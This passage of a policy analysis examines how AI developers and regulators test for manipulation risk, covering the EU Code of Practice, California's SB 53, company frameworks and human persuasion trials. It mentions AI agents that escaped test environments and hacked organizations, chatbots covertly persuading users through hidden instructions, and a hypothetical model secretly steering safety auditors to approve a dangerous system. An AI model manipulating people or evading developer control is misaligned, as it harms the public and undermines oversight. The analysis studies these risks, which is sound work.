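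The Code allows a developer to skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full process. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 3.6 Flash scored far higher than 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of professional work. If Google used this exemption for manipulation, it would have to argue that the benchmark isn't relevant to persuading people. That may be true, but the exemption would be easier to defend with scores from a benchmark that is relevant to persuasion.

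### The requirement for measurable tiers

Signatories must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable for a systemic risk, but not for manipulation or the other risks the Code specifies.

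METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a measurable tier for cyber offense. A model reaches the tier when it can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR wrote the draft from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, so it isn't any company's policy.

An equivalent tier for manipulation might be defined by a trial in which at least 10 percentage points more people follow harmful financial advice from a model than from a leaflet. A signatory could easily measure this difference, but the threshold would be hard to justify. The signatory has to explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and nobody has established how much social harm corresponds to a 10-point difference in a trial.

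OpenAI signed the Code, but its Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, which appears to fall short of what the Code requires. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, because signatories must give the office their full framework but can publish a summary. Google DeepMind has a threshold that it says its models haven't reached, which meets part of the requirement. It is less clear whether the threshold is measurable, because the published wording gives no figure for a "substantial" change in beliefs and behavior.

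The AI Office also receives a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith. The report must include all the results needed to understand the risk, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a detailed justification for releasing the model. Officials may therefore be able to check decisions that outsiders can't, such as Google's judgment that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the company's undisclosed alert threshold.

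### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, but the AI Act still applies to it.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address under these rules. For existing models, enforcement does not begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU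 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties. In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, but on December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

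Those possible investigations concern hacking, so they are unlikely to settle what counts as an adequate test of manipulation. The Commission may not get to that question soon. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Those staff have to cover every systemic risk.

### The Article 5 ban and California's SB 53

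Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes significant harm. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, describes techniques that impair people's free choice without their awareness, or that people can't resist even when they are aware of them.

This ban covers what an AI system does to people, while the Code covers what a model could enable. A chatbot that tricks confused elderly customers into taking ruinous loans could break the ban even if the underlying model is no more persuasive than a typical salesperson. A very persuasive model could pose a systemic risk before anyone has used it to manipulate people. The ban also doesn't require developers to run a trial before release, although evidence from one might help show that a product distorts behavior.

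California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

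Manipulation isn't on this list, so a propaganda campaign that people direct falls outside the definition, however much harm it does. The law covers manipulation indirectly, because its definition of theft includes theft by false pretense. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion on its own initiative could qualify if the frauds counted as a single incident.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework draws on both sets of rules, using the European list of risks and harm figures close to California's. These fit together awkwardly because harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which the Code covers, is hard to measure in deaths or dollar losses.

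### xAI's test for Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, has a section on harmful manipulation. xAI's concern is that a model with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could power large disinformation campaigns or damage a society's ability to work out what is true.

xAI tested Grok 4.20's persuasive ability with MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI had used before dropping persuasion from its risk framework. Each game lasted up to 15 turns, and the opponent was not a person but a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before answering. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games, compared with 13 percent for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that because the model did poorly on such a simple test, its persuasive ability didn't pose a significant risk.

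There is some logic to this. A model that can't trick a weak opponent into saying a word seems unlikely to change the politics of a country. But the inference assumes that the two tasks draw on the same skill, and a model could be bad at steering a conversation toward an odd word while being very good at arguing about immigration or vaccines. OpenAI's deep research tool also did worse at the game than some less advanced models. (The companies' scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI used GPT-4o as the opponent.)

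The apparent decline from Grok 4 is also uncertain, since xAI doesn't report how many games it ran. At these rates, a five-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 290 or more games per model. xAI tested only the single-agent version of Grok 4.20, although it also offers a multi-agent version. Under the Code, signatories' tests should match how they expect people to use a model, so xAI should either test the multi-agent version separately or explain why it doesn't need to.

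In an automated audit that xAI reports in the same card, the rate at which Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse as an agent rose from 18 to 32 percent when the test also changed its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. For Grok 4, the rate was 16 percent with or without the change. xAI acknowledges that Grok 4.20 is more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, and attributes this to the model following such instructions better. Someone setting up a manipulative chatbot would probably use this kind of prompt. The audit covers misuse in general, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.20 would agree to manipulate people or succeed at it.

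### Anthropic and the other developers

In April 2024, Anthropic published a persuasion study in which 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read a short argument for it, and then rated their support again. People wrote some of the arguments, and Anthropic's models wrote the others. Most topics were ones on which people's views are less fixed, such as rules for online content. Newer models were generally more persuasive, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the study, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the human ones.

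The study resembles OpenAI's text trial of GPT-4o more than Google DeepMind's work, because participants read a fixed argument instead of talking to the model. It measured persuasion in general and did not link the result to a risk threshold. In the October 2024 revision of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but decided that the capability wasn't understood well enough to include in its commitments.

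Google DeepMind also considers research on manipulation immature, but responded by creating an exploratory threshold. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a premature threshold could trigger burdensome and unnecessary safeguards or give false reassurance. But a company can test a capability regularly without committing to a fixed response, and regular testing is one of the best ways to understand it. In any case, by signing the Code, Anthropic committed to assessing manipulation and defining tiers for it in Europe.

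| Developer | Treatment of manipulation | Published evidence | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold | Trials of conversations, automated tests | Yes, for several releases |
| OpenAI | Removed from the Preparedness Framework, listed in the Frontier Governance Framework | Persuasion trials, ratings of arguments, games between models | Yes, in 2024 and early 2025 |
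| xAI | Section in the Grok 4.20 system card | Codeword game between models | No |
| Anthropic | Left out of its scaling policy in October 2024, committed to assessment under the Code | Study of written arguments | Yes, in 2024 |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, five months before the final Code, and none of them had a threshold for manipulation. All three covered cyberattacks and at least some weapons of mass destruction, and Microsoft and Amazon also covered risks from AI systems that act autonomously or automate AI research. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have since signed the Code, and so have accepted the same duty to assess manipulation. Meta has not signed it, and would need to show the Commission another way of meeting its obligations for any model that poses a systemic risk.

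## Can AI influence cause harm on the scale the frameworks cover?

European rules require developers to assess manipulation, but they don't establish how much harm it could do. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework makes most sense if severe harm is unlikely, while Google DeepMind thinks future models might do severe harm through manipulation.

For conversations with a model to end in severe harm, the model must change what someone thinks, and the change must last until that person makes a decision and acts on it. Enough people must have similar conversations, and their combined actions must kill people or destroy wealth on a huge scale. Researchers have measured the change in opinion many times. A few have measured how long it lasts and whether people act on it, and one team has measured how often people encounter persuasion in ordinary use. No trial has measured whether people's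 combined actions cause harm on that scale.

The final step is also very large. A model that swindled people out of $1,000 each would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion in damage, the smallest amount that could meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. Politics is a more plausible route to harm on that scale, because a few thousand votes can decide who runs a government. Most of the independent trials concern political opinions.

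### The effect of one conversation

The largest trials were three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up almost 12 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

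Among styles of argument, using facts and evidence made the biggest difference. Models told to argue this way shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

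They also used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. That matters for severity because people can run small open models on their own computers, where no developer can monitor their use or withdraw access.

The same methods made models less accurate. When GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took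 part in the research, suggests that accuracy may fall because a model that keeps adding facts runs out of reliable ones. A propagandist could therefore spread a lot of misinformation unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive model.

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

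Fewer people changed their intended vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada and Poland, where a candidate's support was 6 to 10 points higher among people who talked to the model supporting that candidate than among people who talked to the rival's, compared with 2 to 3 points in the United States. Americans may have had firmer opinions of two very famous politicians. Participants in all these experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

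### Models against skilled human persuaders

If models were no more persuasive than people, their main contribution would be cheap labor. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time. Claude's advantage was larger when the promoted answer was wrong (46 percent against 35). People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right, while those Claude tried to mislead got 55 percent.

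Claude's advantage over people was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question. Quiz takers also complied less after Claude had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident in the right one. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over people.

Newer models have out-persuaded much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 18,978 conversations in which people talked to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, or to human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The models were still more persuasive after the debaters practiced against the AI.

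Human persuaders matched a model only when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human typing speed. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. The model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. The advantage may be smaller in spoken conversation, where a model can't deliver 300 words in a second.

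A model that persuades people better than a canvasser isn't necessarily dangerous on the scale the frameworks cover, since a rich campaign can already hire thousands of canvassers. The difference in cost doesn't seem dramatic either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. Those estimates include the cost of getting voters to see the message, which cheaper text doesn't reduce.

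### How long effects last, and whether people act

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after more than a month, according to the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 contest with human experts, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

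Fading matters less when the decision is hard to undo. A voter whose opinion reverts the week after an election can't change their vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied such decisions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They asked participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

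The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. A model could therefore contribute to harm by getting people who already sympathize with a cause to act on it, without changing anyone's mind.

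In the contest with experts, models were also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are very small commitments, and nobody has shown that a short chat can get people to refuse medical treatment or join a riot.

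### Reaching people in ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers chose a subject and paid people to talk about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for whatever they liked. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

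Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion was equivalent to a shift of 1 point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift wasn't statistically significant.

Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas users of the stealth chatbot may have last read about basic income weeks earlier. But the effect was still only about 0.1 among users whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the final 24 hours.

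The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Elections may come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

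In their study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with members of the public. This lets them reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics, but we can't tell from this how many of those people reply or change their minds. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale.

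Campaigns used AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms. Advertisements can reach people without requiring a reply, but in the 2025 trials a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message. Advertisements therefore reach more people than conversations do, but probably have less effect on each person.

### From a measured effect to votes

Suppose a campaign is working in a state where 5 million people vote, and 10 percent of them talk to its model a month before the election. If the model gains its candidate 2.13 points, as in the American experiment, and a third of the effect survives until election day, the number of extra votes is:

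5,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.0213 × ⅓ = 3,550

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra votes |
|---|---|
| None | 3,550 |
| The model reaches 1% of voters | 355 |
| The model reaches 50% of voters | 17,750 |
| Conversations take place just before the election, with no fading | 10,650 |
| Conversations take place ten months earlier, with 15% of the effect left | About 1,600 |
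| A rival's model reaches a different 10% of voters and gains 1.41 points | 1,200 (net) |

The estimate depends more on how many voters a campaign's model would reach than on the exact size of the measured effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.13-point effect would give between about 2,000 and 5,100 votes, while plausible assumptions about reach change the estimate fiftyfold. No trial shows how many voters would talk to a campaign's model without being paid. The calculation also assumes that people vote as they say they will.

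A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. If 2 million of the state's voters use the chatbot and a hidden instruction shifts their votes by 1 percentage point, the gain is 20,000 votes, more than in any row of the table. But the confidence interval for that 1-point estimate runs from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a high-profile election than on basic income.

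A gain of 20,000 is 0.4 percent of the votes in this example, so it would decide only a close race. Even then, severe harm would require the winner to do something catastrophic that the loser would not have done, and a persuasion trial can't estimate how likely that is.

### The case for limited harm

The field experiment is good evidence that current chatbots are unlikely to change many political opinions in secret. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations had suggested the fewest, but their opinions didn't change more. Velez and colleagues add that people who do discuss politics with chatbots are probably the most politically engaged, and that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

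Opponents can also use the same tools, as the rival campaign does in the table. This works less well if both sides depend on one developer. In the 2026 study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

Society can respond too. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can send the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. Users may also notice. Participants who used the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. These defenses work best against a large public chatbot and would do much less against an influence operation that runs its own model and contacts people privately.

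People are also poor at recognizing false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did learn to distrust a misleading model, but they sometimes already knew the right answer. Someone discussing immigration policy with a well-informed model usually can't check its claims against answers they already know.

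### The case for severe harm

Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions. A determined company could train a model to be more persuasive, as researchers did in the 2025 trials, or have it raise politics more often. Either approach would be easier to detect, but it might do a lot of damage before anyone responded.

Long relationships could also increase AI's influence, because people may trust a familiar assistant more than a stranger in a survey. The evidence for this is slight so far. Participants' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. Those who trusted it moved more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also used the chatbot for only twelve weeks, so the results can't show how much a chatbot could influence someone who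 has confided in it for years.

The argument about powerful individuals is stronger because it doesn't require a model to influence millions of voters. A model could cause large-scale harm by misleading a head of government, or the person who decides whether an AI system is safe to release. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes AI systems that affect both the information people see and how they think about it. Such a system could mislead someone without lying, by emphasizing some evidence and leaving out the rest.

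We can learn little about this possibility from the existing trials, because their participants were members of the public with almost nothing at stake. Officials have advisers and rivals who can challenge a bad argument, but that protection is weaker if the advisers consult the same model.

Some harm may also be too slow for a short trial to detect. Simon doesn't expect AI to have much effect on election results soon, but warns in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" would exclude such a decline unless it were irreversible. The concern remains speculative, and weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

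For now, the evidence favors the view that mass persuasion by current chatbots is a low-severity risk. It is much less informative about influence on a few powerful people, or about a developer that trained its model to persuade and was willing to risk detection.

### Findings that would settle the dispute

For mass persuasion, the most useful finding would be the change in real votes per person targeted, including people who ignore the model. A campaign could randomly choose the neighborhoods where it invites voters to talk to a model trained for persuasion, then compare the official results there with those elsewhere. If the difference were close to zero in several competitive elections, it would be hard to argue that chatbots can change a country's politics this way. A gain of 3 points among everyone targeted, despite opposition from a rival using similar tools, would refute the low-severity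 view for elections. In a state of 5 million voters, that gain would be 150,000 votes.

Testing influence on powerful people requires a different experiment. Researchers could give experienced safety auditors a realistic simulated case, with their usual colleagues and sources, and a model that secretly argues for approving a dangerous system. If the auditors approved the system much more often than a control group did, a model could contribute to severe harm without reaching a large audience. If they rarely approved it, even with a model trained specifically to persuade them, the strongest argument for high severity would be much weaker.

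## Do the trials measure the capability that the thresholds describe?

Google DeepMind's threshold describes a model that can substantially change beliefs and behavior when the stakes are high. Its trials use paid participants who have little to lose, usually in one short session. The trials are good evidence of whether a model reaches the threshold only if the participants' responses indicate how people would respond to a malicious chatbot in real life.

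A difference between a trial and real life distorts the result only if it changes the model's advantage over the cards. Some differences don't, because they affect the people who chat with the model and the people who read cards equally.

### Where a trial overstates or understates the danger

Trials that use invented topics probably overstate the danger. Participants have little attachment to a fund or supplement they first heard of two minutes earlier, so a few good sentences can reverse their preference. The small shifts in support for Harris and Trump suggest that opinions on familiar topics are harder to change. Trials that use invented charities may instead understate a model's effect on donations, because an unknown organization has no reputation for the model to build on.

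Akbulut and colleagues prohibited participants from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't discover that the charities were fictitious. This rule very likely makes the trial overstate the danger too, because outside a trial a doubtful user can look up a claim, ask a friend or stop reading. The rule also applied to participants who read the six cards, but a model can make many more claims than the cards do, so the rule probably increases the model's influence more.

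It is harder to judge how the absence of real harm affects the results. People tend to be more careful with their savings than with a one-dollar bonus, which suggests that trials overstate the danger. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants raise money for a cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The conversation that raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points added only 2.3 clicks, and even that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. But trials may also understate the danger, because ethical limits keep the model from using a manipulator's most effective material. A malicious chatbot could exploit a patient's real fear of dying, and no ethics committee would let researchers do that.

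Single-session trials measure people immediately, which overstates the lasting effect because most changes of opinion fade. They also stop after one conversation, which understates what a trusted chatbot might achieve over months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments that were still present after about two weeks, but it had only 54 participants and can't show what further conversations would add. The eight-week field experiment on basic income found no clear build-up in the effect, although its chatbot rarely raised the subject.

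Text trials may overstate the danger of voice conversations, because models seem to persuade by delivering a lot of information quickly, and speech is slower than text. They understate the danger of a model that imitates a relative's voice, or of an agent that researches its target and keeps in touch by email and phone.

The trials probably understate the danger because they lack personalization, though perhaps only slightly. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on its effect. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while the large political trials of 2025 found that tailoring added less than a point. A chatbot that someone had confided in for months would probably have more information about them than the models in these studies had about their participants.

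Samples of the general population could badly understate the danger. Suppose a model changes the minds of half of a highly susceptible 2 percent of people and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be one percentage point, far too small for Google's trial of 610 people to detect, and only about 12 participants would be susceptible. A malicious group would look for those people. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable populations, companionship and romance to future research.

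Volunteers may also differ from people who would never agree to such a conversation. In the contest with human experts, the models' advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one kind of participant. But everyone in those subgroups had chosen to take part, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

These errors can make a trial's result too high or too low, and nobody knows by how much, so a company can't correct the result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

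### The choice of comparison

A trial's result also depends on what the researchers compare the model with, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Cards with fixed arguments | Does a conversation influence people more than a short text? |
| A skilled human persuader | Is the model better than the people a malicious group could hire? |
| Ordinary web search | Does the model influence people more than what they would find for themselves? |
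| The previous model | Has the danger grown since the last release? |

Cards and human persuaders both meet Google DeepMind's requirement of a baseline without generative AI, and a malicious group could hire human persuaders. In the contest with human experts, the models moved opinions by about 13 points among the people whom researchers later followed up, but their lead over elite debaters was only 4.6 points. A company that used debaters as its baseline would therefore report roughly a third of the effect. Even a model that equaled a debater could add a lot of harm, though, because a group could run thousands of copies at once.

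For biological weapons, Google's experts judge the model's answers against what the internet already provides, and the laboratory trial that Google considered for Gemini 3 Pro gave its control group internet access only. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used a similar comparison for shopping. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalog and received it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top without disclosing it. Others talked to a model, and when no limits were placed on how it could persuade them, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored title, substantially more than with the search page. Because the search page favored the same titles, the difference shows what the model added to an existing commercial bias.

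In a trial about public policy, people who searched the web would probably find arguments on both sides. They might change their minds less than people who read six one-sided cards, so the model would look stronger when compared with web search than with the cards. If the people talking to the model could also search the web, its advantage might shrink.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can't show how dangerous either one is. If the older model was already over the threshold, finding no difference would suggest that the newer one is over it too.

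The health trials show that a strong baseline can make a model look weak. If the health cards had strengthened beliefs as rarely as the finance cards did, the model with instructions to manipulate would have had an odds ratio of about 7 instead of 1.04. The finance odds ratio would have fallen from 4.76 to 0.7 if the finance cards had been as strong as the health cards, meaning that reading the cards would have strengthened beliefs more often than talking to the model.

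Adding a group that receives no persuasion would largely solve this problem. In the petition experiments, for example, the control group talked to a model about a neutral, non-political subject. If a trial included such a group as well as the card readers, researchers could compare both the model and the cards with no persuasion at all, and so measure the full effect of each.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies of misuse compare people using ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. For manipulation, the people would be campaigners trying to persuade an audience. This comparison would measure how much a model helps the person misusing it, which is what a misuse threshold describes. Google's trials test only the model working alone, under instructions the researchers wrote.

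### How hard the testers push the model

A trial also understates the danger if the model performs below its ability or the testers don't find the best way to use it. OpenAI's written rule for its Tracked Categories is that testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. They may also train the model further if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The rule doesn't apply to persuasion because OpenAI no longer tracks it.

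Google DeepMind's framework also calls for suitable supporting software and computing power. But Google doesn't say in its report on the November 2025 trial whether it removed the model's refusals, or whether it tried several sets of instructions and kept the best. It tried harder to draw out the model's abilities in cybersecurity, where it gave the model 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any succeeded.

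Refusals probably had little effect on the policy trials, because Gemini 3 Pro agreed to argue for almost anything in other tests. They may have mattered more in the health trials, where Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model less engaging. With a more cautious model, refusals could largely determine the result, and a low score would then be weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

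The choice of instructions may be a bigger problem. Google DeepMind gave the model a list of manipulative tactics, which isn't necessarily the best way to change people's minds. In its policy trials, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and in the political trials of 2025, facts worked best. The best instructions also depend on the outcome being measured. In the second petition experiment, telling the model to provide information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the model combine seven strategies. Testers who chose instructions by their effect on opinions would underestimate the model's effect on behavior.

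If the strongest instructions mostly produce accurate facts, a trial that uses them measures persuasion rather than manipulation. Google would presumably answer that its framework covers harmful outcomes, however the model brings them about. That is a reasonable position, but it means the threshold applies to harmful persuasion in general, despite its name.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman makes the related criticism that OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, when a safety decision needs an upper bound. He suggests adding a buffer based on a conservative estimate of what better methods would achieve. The 2025 trials give a rough idea of how large that buffer should be for persuasion. Training a second model to pick the best replies raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, so a buffer of at least half the measured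 effect seems sensible.

### Attempts as a substitute for effects

Counting how often a model tries to persuade people is easier than measuring whether it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, count these attempts using requests that range from harmless opinions about dessert to terrorist recruitment. They introduced their test in August 2025 after noticing that leading models almost always refused to help with a crime when asked directly, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one.

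In February 2026, they reported results for newer models on topics that are plainly harmful, such as violence and human trafficking.

| Model | Share of requests in which it tried to persuade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1, either setting | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5, either setting | Near zero |

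GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much more willing on other controversial subjects, refusing only 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI. The wording of the instructions also mattered somewhat. When the researchers removed two sentences, one describing the task as research and another urging the model to try as hard as it could, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on plainly harmful topics was 75 percent.

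More reasoning might make Gemini 3 Pro more persuasive, but it also makes the model refuse more often. Testers who use the highest reasoning setting to measure the model's full capability therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, they may get a weaker result than a misuser would get at the lowest setting.

These rates are good evidence about safeguards but poor evidence about persuasive ability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 belong to the two families that now refuse extreme requests, and both were in the contest that debating champions lost. A refusal is also no evidence of what happens when someone gets around it. Kowal and colleagues don't claim to measure whether persuasion succeeds, and they acknowledge that testing this on people with such topics would be unethical.

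Attempt rates may not carry over from one task to another either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios across six settings. In one setting, a model sold a product and answered a buyer's questions about its defects. In another, it argued for a false claim before a jury of other models. The paper ranked the models by how manipulative they were in five of the six settings when the instructions permitted manipulation. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that was most manipulative in the jury debate was the least manipulative as a seller.

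With only six models, the correlation between any two settings is very uncertain, although the average over all ten pairs is more reliable. The settings also measure different things. The debate score measures how far the jurors changed their minds, the sales score counts misleading answers, and a third setting measures how little a model contributes to a shared fund, which is closer to selfishness than manipulation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the scoring. Still, anyone who treats manipulativeness as a single trait would have to explain why the rankings differed so much. In human trials on finance, policy and health, results in one area also didn't predict results in the others, so a low result in one context is weak evidence about the rest.

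### What a trial can rule out and rule in

A trial gives the model easy conditions, so failure is informative. A model that couldn't change captive volunteers' minds about an unfamiliar fund would be unlikely to talk wary people out of their life savings. OpenAI similarly says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. But Gemini 3 Pro didn't fail, so the decision about its release depended on the size of the effect.

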